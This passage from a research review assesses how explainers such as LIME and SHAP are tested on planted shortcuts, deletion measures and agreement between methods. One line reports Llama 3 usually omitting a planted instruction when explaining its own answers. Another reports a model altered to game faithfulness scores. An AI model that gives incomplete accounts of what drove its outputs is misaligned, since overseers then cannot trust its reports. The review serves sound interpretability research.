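Chen and colleagues inferred from the networks' low error rates that the networks had learned to use the true features. This is doubtful for the additive task. In the formula as printed, the first term ranges from −100 to 100, while the other three terms add up to about 3 on average. By a rough calculation, those three terms change which label is more likely for only about 1% of inputs. A network could therefore ignore features 2, 3 and 4 and make almost no extra errors. If it did, an explainer that correctly gave those features no importance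 would get a worse score.

Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user deciding which predictions to trust. They trained several kinds of classifier on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, then labeled a random 25% of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing all of these features from the review changed it. The simulated user saw only LIME's ten-word explanation. The user removed the untrustworthy words from LIME's linear model and distrusted the prediction if the linear model's output changed.

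The score was F1, which is high only if the user trusts most of the trustworthy predictions and few of the others. LIME scored highest for all four classifiers on both sets of reviews. For logistic regression on the book reviews, a gradient-based explainer scored 84.0, and a greedy method, which deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes, scored 53.7.

The greedy method was at a disadvantage because it returns no weights, so the simulated user distrusted a prediction if the method listed even one untrustworthy word. When a quarter of all features are untrustworthy, ten words chosen at random include at least one untrustworthy word 94% of the time. A user who follows this rule will reject most predictions even if the list is accurate. LIME had an advantage because the test defined trustworthiness by the effects of deletion, and LIME fits its linear model to those effects.

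The simulation assumes that users recognize every untrustworthy feature, subtract its weight exactly, and never object to a good one. It therefore tests whether LIME's explanations contain enough information for an ideal reader.

In a second simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues planted actual faults by adding ten artificial features, each of which appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data the rate was 10% for both classes, so a classifier that relied on these features would do worse there. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user looked at a handful of explanations, marked any artificial features in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions affected by those features. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often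 than the greedy method did. It worked best when an algorithm chose which predictions to explain so that the explanations covered as many important features as possible. However, this simulation also assumed that the user could already recognize the artificial features.

### Making a network depend on the planted feature

A network may not need a planted feature even if the feature predicts the label perfectly. An earlier experiment placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched their class and relied on the assumption that the network used only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could classify the images from either the background or the animal alone.

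Their solution is to make the original features less useful. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, and then add the planted feature according to the new label. A network that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the original image contains no information about the new label. A network that still reaches 95% accuracy must be using the planted feature.

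The network can also use the feature's absence. If only positive images have a watermark in the corner, an empty corner is a good reason to predict negative. Zhou and colleagues therefore count weight on the corner as correct whether or not the watermark is there.

The researchers trained 100 image networks to tell apart similar bird species, each with r = 0.5 and one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, a change in brightness, or a change in hue. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured the share of an explainer's total absolute weight that fell in the altered region. This share should have been close to 100%.

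None of the five explainers, which included LIME and SHAP, consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its weight in the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image. A random explanation would have scored 40%. Some of the shortfall may be noise, because small positive and negative weights on many parts of the image add up when signs are ignored. But noise does not explain why the results depended so much on the type of alteration. SHAP detected larger watermarks better, and the explainers usually detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. An explainer that deletes parts of the image can easily hide a watermark but is unlikely to create one.

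Zhou and colleagues also varied r. Suppose r = 0.7 and the network is perfect. Its accuracy is 50% with no information, 100% with the altered region, and at most 70% with only the rest of the image. The altered region adds 50 points if it is added first and at least 30 if it is added second, an average of at least 40 out of a total gain of 50. Its Shapley share is therefore at least 80%, and in general at least 1.5 − r. SHAP's weights followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations. That mismatch is weaker evidence against SHAP than the first result, because the calculation divides up the network's accuracy over many images, while SHAP divides up a single output.

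In experiments on text, researchers tested networks with built-in explanations instead of LIME or SHAP. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. One kind of network used attention weights, which set how much each word counts in the network's summary of the text. Because the labels were random, this network must have used the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention in the test reviews, where they made up 7.9% of the words.

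Select-then-predict networks like the one in the beer experiment did much better on this task. The researchers set the networks to select between 7% and 15% of the words, and with one exception the networks picked out the articles almost as well as that share allowed. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The networks then also selected articles from the other half, especially those trained to select by reinforcement learning. This supports Camburu and colleagues' decision not to treat every selected word as important.

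### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested LIME on text. They used two datasets of movie reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or harmless, and invented marker words that did not occur in any of them. They added examples with these markers until each dataset was 20% larger. There were three kinds of shortcut:

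- A single marker determines the label.
- A marker determines the label only if a second special word is also present.
- Two markers determine the label by the order in which they appear.

The last two resemble shortcuts that networks learn from real reviews, such as "3 out of 10", where no single word is enough.

The researchers confirmed that networks trained on the altered data relied on the markers. These networks labeled new examples that contained markers with at least 99.7% accuracy. Networks trained on the original data scored 50% on the same examples, so nothing else in the text could have predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell by at most 0.6 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the fault.

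The experiments used an LSTM, which processes text word by word, and BERT, an early pretrained language model. An explainer's precision was the share of the shortcut's words that it ranked at the top, meaning first place for a single marker and the first two places for a pair. The table averages precision over the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text. The "gradient" method measures how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in a word's embedding.

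| Network | Shortcut | LIME | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Single marker | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| | Marker with second word | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| | Ordered pair | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| BERT | Single marker | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| | Marker with second word | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| | Ordered pair | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

LIME almost always found a single marker, but it missed about a quarter of the words in the two-word shortcuts. This may be partly because the network goes back to relying on the ordinary words once either half of a pair is missing. LIME's altered copies are more likely to lack at least one word of a pair than to lack a single marker, so ordinary words have more influence on its linear model. If so, LIME correctly describes the network's behavior on shortened texts, as SHAP would for "nice" in the review "nice, very good", but it would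 still mislead a developer looking for the shortcut.

The gradient was the best explainer for BERT, where it was nearly perfect, and the worst for the LSTM, where it usually found only one word of a pair. Small choices mattered as much as the type of explainer. A word's gradient is a vector, and the table uses the vector's length. When Bastings and colleagues used the average of its components instead, precision on BERT fell below 0.5 for every shortcut and dataset. LIME's precision for a single marker in the toxicity data rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies to 1.00 with 3,000. The results come from one trained network per setting, and the experiment did not include SHAP or L2X.

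The same design works for language models that explain their own answers. Puli and colleagues planted an instruction to swap two adjectives, and Llama 3 usually failed to list it when explaining its answers.

### When the user does not know what to look for

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew where the planted feature was and scored the explainer on whether it pointed there. Someone auditing a real network doesn't have that information. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) consider an engineer who receives a network for grading arthritis in knee X-rays without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

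They planted three shortcuts in the training data, each in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a faint blur in the background. The images were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To measure how much a network relied on a shortcut, they took images that the network did not assign to the shortcut's class, added the shortcut, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for each of the three shortcuts.

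#### Feature attribution

The first group of explainers produced heatmaps, which mark the important parts of an image. All four used gradients, so the results do not apply directly to LIME, SHAP or L2X. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The ideal heatmap for a faulty network marks only the shortcut. The table gives the range of average scores across the four explainers and three sets of images.

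| Heatmaps compared | What it measures | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network with the ideal, shortcut present | Detection of a known shortcut | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Sound network with the ideal, shortcut present | False alarms | 0.41–0.81 | Not reported |
| Faulty network with sound network, shortcut present | False alarms | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |
| Faulty network with sound network, shortcut absent | Missed warnings about an unknown shortcut | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |

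The heatmaps for faulty networks highlighted the tag, but so did many of the heatmaps for sound networks, which had not learned to use it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for faulty networks and 0.76 for sound ones. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the network was faulty.

The scores for blur are much lower, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explainers could not reliably detect it even when the user knew about it. However, the main blur results for the bone-age images are 0.13 to 0.21, while a table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. The paper does not explain the difference, so the blur scores are uncertain.

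The last row represents a user who sees only images without the shortcut. High similarity means that the faulty network's explanations look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations gave no sign of the fault, but by their own rule of thumb the similarity was weak for three of the four explainers (0.32 to 0.42 for the tag), so those heatmaps did differ. The table doesn't give the similarity between two sound networks trained separately. If that is also about 0.4, the difference doesn't indicate a fault.

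#### Concepts and training examples

TCAV, a concept activation method, measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. For the bone-age task, the concepts were the planted shortcuts and parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would examine. When the researchers tested the shortcuts as concepts, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. With only the medical concepts, the scores for faulty and sound networks were too similar to tell apart.

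Another method, ACE, cuts images into segments and tests those as concepts, so users do not have to propose any. In a trial by Adebayo and colleagues, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The training-point ranking used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. When an image contained a planted shortcut, a faulty network's top examples more often contained the shortcut too. To notice this, the user has to choose an image with the shortcut and recognize what the examples have in common. A standard quality check counts how many of the top examples belong to the same class as the image, and faulty networks scored higher on it because the shortcut occurred in only one class. A user could mistake the higher score for a sign that the network was sound.

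### A dispute about the measures

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these measures cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They tested the measures on artificial heatmaps that were either ideal or random noise. For detection of a known shortcut, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. For warnings about an unknown shortcut, where lower is better, they scored 0.991 and 0.996 respectively. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two images of random noise have almost no structural similarity, so the result seems to depend on how strong the noise is or how the images are scaled. A score is hard to interpret without knowing what noise would score in the same setting.

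They instead trained a classifier to recognize faulty networks from their explanations. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and then judged explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. The explainer's score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% means that the explanations contain no usable information about the fault.

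All the explainers that Cardozo and colleagues tested scored above 50%. Integrated Gradients scored 72% to 83% on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for images outside the shortcut's class that did not contain the shortcut. The researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person.

This result is compatible with the earlier ones, although the paper presents it as a contrast, because explanations can contain evidence of a fault that people cannot see. The classifier had also learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut, and an auditor would not have that help. The shortcut was unknown only in the sense that the classifier was not given its location. To show that explanations reveal unknown faults, one would have to train the classifier on some shortcuts and test it on others.

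### Suspected and unsuspected faults

A user who suspects a particular shortcut knows which inputs to examine, which class to explain and where in the explanation to look. Adebayo and colleagues advise users of heatmaps to choose images that contain the suspected feature and to request the explanation for the class that the feature predicts. A user with no suspicion has to find such an input by luck. If a shortcut occurs in 1% of inputs, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen explanations has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. Even if it appears, it may be one of several highlighted features, some of which the network does not use.

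But a user who already suspects a particular feature hardly needs an explainer, because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, they can run the network with and without that feature. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test to decide which of their networks were faulty. Explainers would be most valuable for finding faults that nobody has thought of, but that is the use for which these experiments provide the weakest evidence.

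### From planted faults to natural ones

Most differences between planted and natural shortcuts make the planted ones easier to find. Many planted shortcuts predict the label perfectly, whereas general praise for a beer predicts its palate rating only fairly well. A network that has learned a natural shortcut probably combines it with good evidence, so the shortcut will have a smaller weight in an explanation. Planted features also occupy a known place in the input, while a natural shortcut such as a reviewer's writing style is spread over the whole text, so no short list of words would show it.

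Invented markers and hospital tags also look out of place, unlike the ordinary words that serve as shortcuts in beer reviews.

The networks treated as sound in these experiments may have faults. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could rely on shortcuts already in the data, since they ruled out only the three they had planted. Some apparent false alarms could be correct detections of a fault nobody had checked for.

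For these reasons, an explainer's failure on a planted shortcut is more informative than its success. If it misses a watermark that alone determines the label, there is little reason to expect it to find a weaker and less visible cue in the same kind of network. Bastings and colleagues' results show that success on one type of network may not even carry over to another. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a dry run, in which developers train similar networks that must use certain known features and check that the explainer finds them before they use it on the real network.

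## Deletion tests and agreement between explainers on ordinary models

Most networks in use have no word-selecting stage and no planted feature, so nobody has even partial knowledge of which words they relied on. To compare explainers on such networks, researchers usually delete the words that an explainer ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. They also run the same explainer several times to see whether its explanation changes, and check whether different explainers agree. These checks need only the model and some inputs.

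### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the two basic measures their usual form. Let p(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its prediction for text x, and let R be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

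The small network in the section on LIME and SHAP scored the review "smooth but slightly thin" 0.7. If an explainer highlights only "smooth", its comprehensiveness is 0.3, because deleting that word lowers the score to 0.4. Its sufficiency is −0.1, because "smooth" alone scores 0.8. The sufficiency is negative because the words deleted to measure it included the criticism.

LIME and SHAP give weights to many words, so the tester has to decide how many count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either used the average number of words that human annotators had marked, or averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. A deletion curve avoids this choice because the tester removes every word, one at a time, in the explainer's order. The table shows two curves for the example. In the first, words are removed in order of their exact Shapley values, from the most positive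 to the most negative. The second uses the reverse order.

| Order of deletion | Full text | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | Empty | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smooth, slightly, but, thin | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| thin, but, slightly, smooth | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A smaller area under the deletion curve is better because it means the score falls sooner. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds words in the explainer's order, so a larger area is better.

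Small decisions about the procedure can change the result even when the explanation stays the same. If the tester ranks words by the size of their weights and ignores the signs, "thin" moves to second place. Deleting the top two words then leaves a score of 0.5 instead of the 0.3 left by the signed order, so comprehensiveness drops from 0.4 to 0.2.

DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, gradients, attention weights and a random ranking on seven text datasets. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on six. On five datasets, attention best matched the words that human annotators had marked, but on two datasets its deletion scores were almost the same as those of the random ranking. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that even the annotators' highlights need not score well on comprehensiveness or sufficiency. That makes sense because these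 measures depend on which words affect the model's prediction, while the annotators marked words that justify the label.

The scores also depend on the model. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a legal language model with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Accuracy and fairness stayed about the same, but the sufficiency of SHAP's explanations got worse in all five training runs. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. So a change in a deletion score did not indicate a change in fairness, and a sufficiency score from one model is weak evidence of how the same explainer will do on another.

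### Texts unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion tests is that they measure how the model behaves on texts unlike any in its training data. Suppose a network has learned that very short reviews tend to be lukewarm. Deleting half of a review then moves the score toward the middle, whichever words the tester deletes. The drop would count as evidence that the explainer had found important words, even though the shorter length caused it.

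Hsia and colleagues, who also found a way to defeat EVAL-X, exploited this weakness. They greatly improved a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores by changing how it responded to partial texts, without changing its predictions or explanations for complete texts.

Deleting random words also shortens the text, so comparing an explainer with a random ranking removes part of the problem. But deleting the explainer's top words may still leave the text that the network handles worst, so researchers have looked for more thorough remedies.

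#### Retraining and replacement

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a test called Remove and Retrain. It deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new network on what remains, and measures the loss of accuracy. Because the new network is trained on examples with deleted features, the altered test examples resemble its training data. In their experiments on images, several popular gradient-based explainers did no better than a random ranking.

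The drawback is that the new network can learn to use other features instead. If a network relies on both "smooth finish" and "rich body" and the two usually occur together, a network retrained without "smooth finish" can use "rich body" and lose almost no accuracy. The test would then suggest that the original network did not use "smooth finish". Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, note that people often use post-hoc explainers on models they cannot access. Puli and colleagues proved that the test can also give a perfect score to an explanation that encodes the label.

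Another remedy is to replace the deleted words with others that fit the context, as a conditional value function does. But the replacement may restore the information the tester wanted to remove. A language model filling the gap in "a ___ and creamy beer" may well produce "rich" or "smooth", and if the score hardly changes, the original word will seem unimportant even though the network relied on it.

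#### Training the model on texts with gaps

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the fault lies with the target model, because ordinary training does nothing to make its response to missing words meaningful. In this paper of August 2026, they call an explanation faithful, for a chosen set of interventions on the model, if it meets two conditions:

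- Agreement: the explanation's weights predict the effect of each intervention to within a set tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included inputs like those that the interventions produce.

How well an explainer agrees with deletion tests depends heavily on which deletions are tested. Deleting "slightly" from "smooth but slightly thin" lowers the score by 0.10. LIME's weight for the word is 0.08 and its Shapley value is 0.05, so LIME is closer. But if "thin" is already gone, deleting "slightly" has no effect, so the Shapley value is closer. With a tolerance of 0.05, LIME would pass the first test and fail the second, while SHAP would pass both.

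To make deletion tests valid, Madsen and colleagues trained their own language model, Steerling-8B, to restore masked words. The share of masked words varied from none to all, so a text with gaps is a normal input for this model. On standard benchmarks, it came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Steerling-8B's explanations score each word by the effect of masking it alone, so they automatically agree with a test that masks single words. Redundancy is still a problem, because if either of two phrases is enough for a prediction, every word in both scores zero. The approach also offers limited help to someone auditing an existing network. They could train it further on masked texts, but would then be explaining a different network from the one in use.

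### How LIME and SHAP score on deletion tests

LIME and Kernel SHAP compute their weights by deleting groups of words, as a deletion test does. This gives them an advantage on these tests over gradients and attention, which use no deletions, and it partly explains LIME's success in the experiments of DeYoung and colleagues. An explainer that simply searched for the most damaging deletions would have the highest comprehensiveness.

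In the November 2026 audit *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay compared explainers that all rely on deletion. The audit examined small language models that return a probability for each of several given answers and write no text. The main test used 100 inputs and a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Some inputs were pairs of sentences, and the model had to judge whether the first implied the second. The others were invented emergency-room notes, and the model had to judge how urgently the patient needed care. The model received each input both as a multiple-choice question and as a yes-or-no question.

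Delaunay also tested a variant of Kernel SHAP that explains the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the probability p, because a nearly certain model's probability hardly changes when one of two good reasons for its prediction is removed. For example, a fall in log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better), averaged over the top 1% to 50% of words. "One word" ranks words by the effect of deleting each one alone.

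| Task | Measure | One word | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Log-odds variant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, multiple choice | Comprehensiveness | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.195 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.277 | 0.289 | 0.260 | 0.287 | 0.528 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | Comprehensiveness | 0.466 | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.497 | 0.156 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0.220 | 0.343 |
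| Emergency notes, multiple choice | Comprehensiveness | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.446 | 0.056 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.059 | −0.022 | −0.065 | −0.053 | 0.393 |
| Emergency notes, yes or no | Comprehensiveness | 0.382 | 0.455 | 0.422 | 0.445 | 0.052 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.013 | −0.096 | −0.108 | −0.124 | 0.366 |

All the explainers did far better than a random ranking. LIME and the two versions of SHAP also had higher comprehensiveness than single-word deletion in every row. But on the sentence pairs, single-word deletion had better sufficiency than LIME and the log-odds variant, and it had the best insertion curves. Delaunay's description of LIME and SHAP as consistently better is therefore not quite right.

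Single-word deletion can miss redundant evidence. One of the notes describes a patient who is having a seizure and is in shock. Either condition alone is an emergency, and deleting a word about one leaves the other in the note. LIME and SHAP delete many words at once, so they can detect that both conditions matter. However, they ran the model up to 512 times per explanation, while single-word deletion needs one run per word and one for the full text.

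These results show that LIME and SHAP summarize this model's response to deletions well. They are weaker evidence about how the model handles complete texts, and one comparison in the audit suggests how large the difference could be. When Delaunay replaced words with a mask placeholder that the model had not been trained on, the random ranking's comprehensiveness rose in all four settings. For the multiple-choice question on sentence pairs, it rose from 0.195 to 0.297 while the best explainer's fell from 0.664 to 0.598, which narrowed the gap by about a third. Some of the effect on the prediction therefore came from the placeholder itself, regardless of which words it replaced.

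Single-word deletion had the lowest comprehensiveness, but it would have ranked first if the explainers had been judged by how sensible their output looked. Delaunay knew which sentences in the emergency notes contained the decisive clinical signs. Single-word deletion placed 55% to 56% of its top words in those sentences, compared with 50% to 52% for LIME and 48% to 49% for both versions of SHAP. This doesn't show that single-word deletion was more faithful, because nobody knows whether the model relied on those sentences.

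### SHAP and effects inside a language model

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal features without changing the text. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and short sentences from movie reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence was favorable, and used SHAP to explain the probes' predictions.

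To measure a feature's effect, they increased its value inside the language model and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 features and compared the results with the average SHAP values. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Probe | SHAP and size of effect | SHAP and direction of effect |
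|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

SHAP predicted the size of the effects weakly. Its correlations with their direction were not statistically different from zero.

Much of this apparently serious failure may have causes other than SHAP. SHAP explained the probes, but the effects were measured on the language model, and a probe can rely on a feature that the language model doesn't use to predict the next word. For the linear probe, the software computes SHAP values exactly, so sampling error cannot explain the mismatch.

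The averaging also accounts for much of the missing direction. For a linear probe, the average SHAP value of feature j is

wⱼ × (mean of feature j in the test sentences − mean of feature j in the background sentences)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight for the feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed drew both sets of sentences at random from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is mostly chance, and so is its sign. The weight wⱼ alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

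The SHAP values for individual sentences don't have this problem, but they were not much better. Among features active in the sentence, the correlations for the linear probe were 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction, and both were below 0.1 for the neural probe. The study is therefore good evidence that a SHAP explanation of a probe is a poor guide to the underlying language model, but weak evidence about SHAP's accuracy when it is applied directly to the model people want to understand.

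Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences and checked whether SHAP gave high ranks to the features whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 after they added a clause with an opinion and 0.52 after they deleted the opinion word. Zhou and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for watermarks in images.

### SHAP and rationales from language models

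Users can ask a large language model for its reasons. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, June 2026) compared such answers with SHAP explanations. The task was to score the quality of a teacher's feedback from 1 to 7 using a lesson transcript. The researchers trained eight smaller models for this task and used SHAP to explain their scores. Nine large language models scored the transcripts from instructions and examples, then listed the ten sentences that had most influenced the score. The researchers deleted the top ten sentences one at a time from 1,230 transcript segments and had the same model score each segment again.

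Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful, but their averages for this test hardly differ. Each deletion changed the score by about 0.018 points on average with SHAP and 0.017 with the language models' own lists. The largest change for any model, 0.039, came from a language model's list. They base their conclusion more on tests in which they exchanged the lists. Sentences chosen by language models had little effect on the smaller models' scores, while SHAP's top sentence often changed the language models' scores noticeably. SHAP had an advantage in the tests on the smaller models, because those were the models it had explained.

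The trained models had also learned little from the text. Their average error was 0.96 to 1.00 points, and a constant guess had an error of 0.96. The best of them gave almost every segment a score close to 4.1. SHAP did find sentences that mattered more than others to the most responsive trained model. Deleting all ten sentences changed that model's score by a third of a point, compared with less than a tenth of a point for random sentences of the same length.

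SHAP's list and a language model's list shared, on average, only one or two of their ten sentences. Both lists could be right, because they explained different models.

### Variation between runs

LIME works from a random sample of altered texts, so it can explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next. Suppose two words have true weights of 0.10 and 0.08, and sampling adds an independent random error of about 0.02 to each. LIME will rank the words in the wrong order in roughly a quarter of runs. Using four times as many altered texts would halve the errors and reduce that share to about 8%.

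Delaunay measured the effect on ten texts by comparing rankings from small samples with a reference ranking from 1,024 partial texts. For the multiple-choice questions, LIME's rank correlation was 0.62 with 128 partial texts and 0.79 with 512. Kernel SHAP's correlations were slightly higher, at 0.67 and 0.84. Even with 512 partial texts, LIME's top fifth of words overlapped with the reference by only 77%. An auditor looking at the top few words could therefore see a different one after a second run.

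The simplest check is to run the explainer several times and report only the features that keep their place in the ranking. Fixing the random seed makes the software return the same explanation each time, but that explanation is no more accurate than one from any other run. Once trained, L2X has no randomness and gives the same explanation each time, although a second training run might produce a different selector.

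Stability is only a minimum requirement, because a program that always highlighted the first three words of a text would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the model.

#### The randomization check

Some image explainers produced heatmaps that barely depended on what the model had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so its explanations should change. Plain gradients did change, but two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same heatmaps after the upper layers had become random. These heatmaps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without a trained network.

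The check became a standard first test for heatmaps. It is less informative for LIME and Kernel SHAP, which use only the model's outputs. If random weights change those outputs, the explanations will normally change too, so both methods should pass almost automatically. An explainer that fails the check is useless for auditing, but it may pass and still rank the wrong word as most important.

### Disagreement between explainers

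Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers in their work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist described a rejected loan where one explainer counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the rejection and another counted it as a reason against. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

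To measure disagreement, Krishna and colleagues compared the top k features of two explanations. Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists. Rank agreement counts only the common features that have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. The team applied these and other measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based explainers, using large enough samples that random variation should have had little effect.

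The explainers disagreed most on text. For a network that sorted news items by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when they scored whole regions of the image, but two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

These figures are easy to misread without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. The news items had about 44 words on average, so two random rankings would have a rank agreement of about 0.02 and a feature agreement of 0.25. Rank agreement is also very strict. If two explainers rank the words identically except that one puts an extra word first, every other word moves down a place and rank agreement is zero, although 10 of their top 11 words are the same. Feature agreement can be high by chance in the data on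 criminal defendants, which had only seven features, because two random lists of five would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

In 86% of responses to a second study, participants either resolved disagreements between explainers by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite, or did not know how to resolve them.

#### Why disagreement does not prove an error

Explainers with different definitions of importance can give different correct answers, as the models with written rules showed. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend checking first that both explainers explain the same output and use the same features and value function. A difference between SHAP and Integrated Gradients may only reflect different settings. A method that gives different rankings on different runs with the same settings is itself unstable.

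A single explainer can also give different explanations when the user changes its settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, treats this as part of the same problem as disagreement between explainers, because the reference value used in place of a missing feature can strongly affect the result. Two auditors who both report using "SHAP" may therefore have measured different things if their settings differed.

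Explanations may also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the SHAP explanations of pairs of models that made the same predictions, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, and in 8.0% the two lists shared no features. Repeated runs on the same model gave identical values, which rules out sampling error, though not a badly chosen value function. If two models reached the same decision, an auditor might find sex among the top three reasons for one model but not the other. Both explanations could be accurate, and the finding would matter because only one of the models is used to make decisions.

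#### Why agreement does not prove faithfulness

Agreement between explainers is reassuring only if they could have made different mistakes. LIME and Kernel SHAP both delete words and fit a linear model, so if the target model responds strangely to partial texts, both explanations will be wrong in similar ways. Explainers can also agree because they reduce to the same formula. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient-based method do this for the linear probe of Xie and Al-Moubayed, so they agree perfectly. For the neural probe, the three methods are distinct. Their rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the measured effects on the language model.

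LIME and SHAP ranked the same two words as most important in the "gorgeous" beer review, but the last stage of the network had received neither word.

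## Retraining tests of explanations by training example

Example-based explainers name the training examples whose absence would have changed the prediction most. The natural test is to remove those examples, retrain the network and see how the prediction changes. A deletion test instead removes words from the input and leaves the network unchanged. The experiment on the beer network does not cover example-based explainers. Camburu and colleagues list them as a separate type, and their test counts errors in rankings of words, which these explainers do not produce. The error rates for LIME, SHAP and L2X therefore do not indicate how often example-based explainers fail.

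### Influence functions

Retraining the network without each training example in turn would take one training run per example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. They calculated how the trained parameters would respond to a tiny change in one example's weight, then extrapolated to estimate the effect of removing that example.

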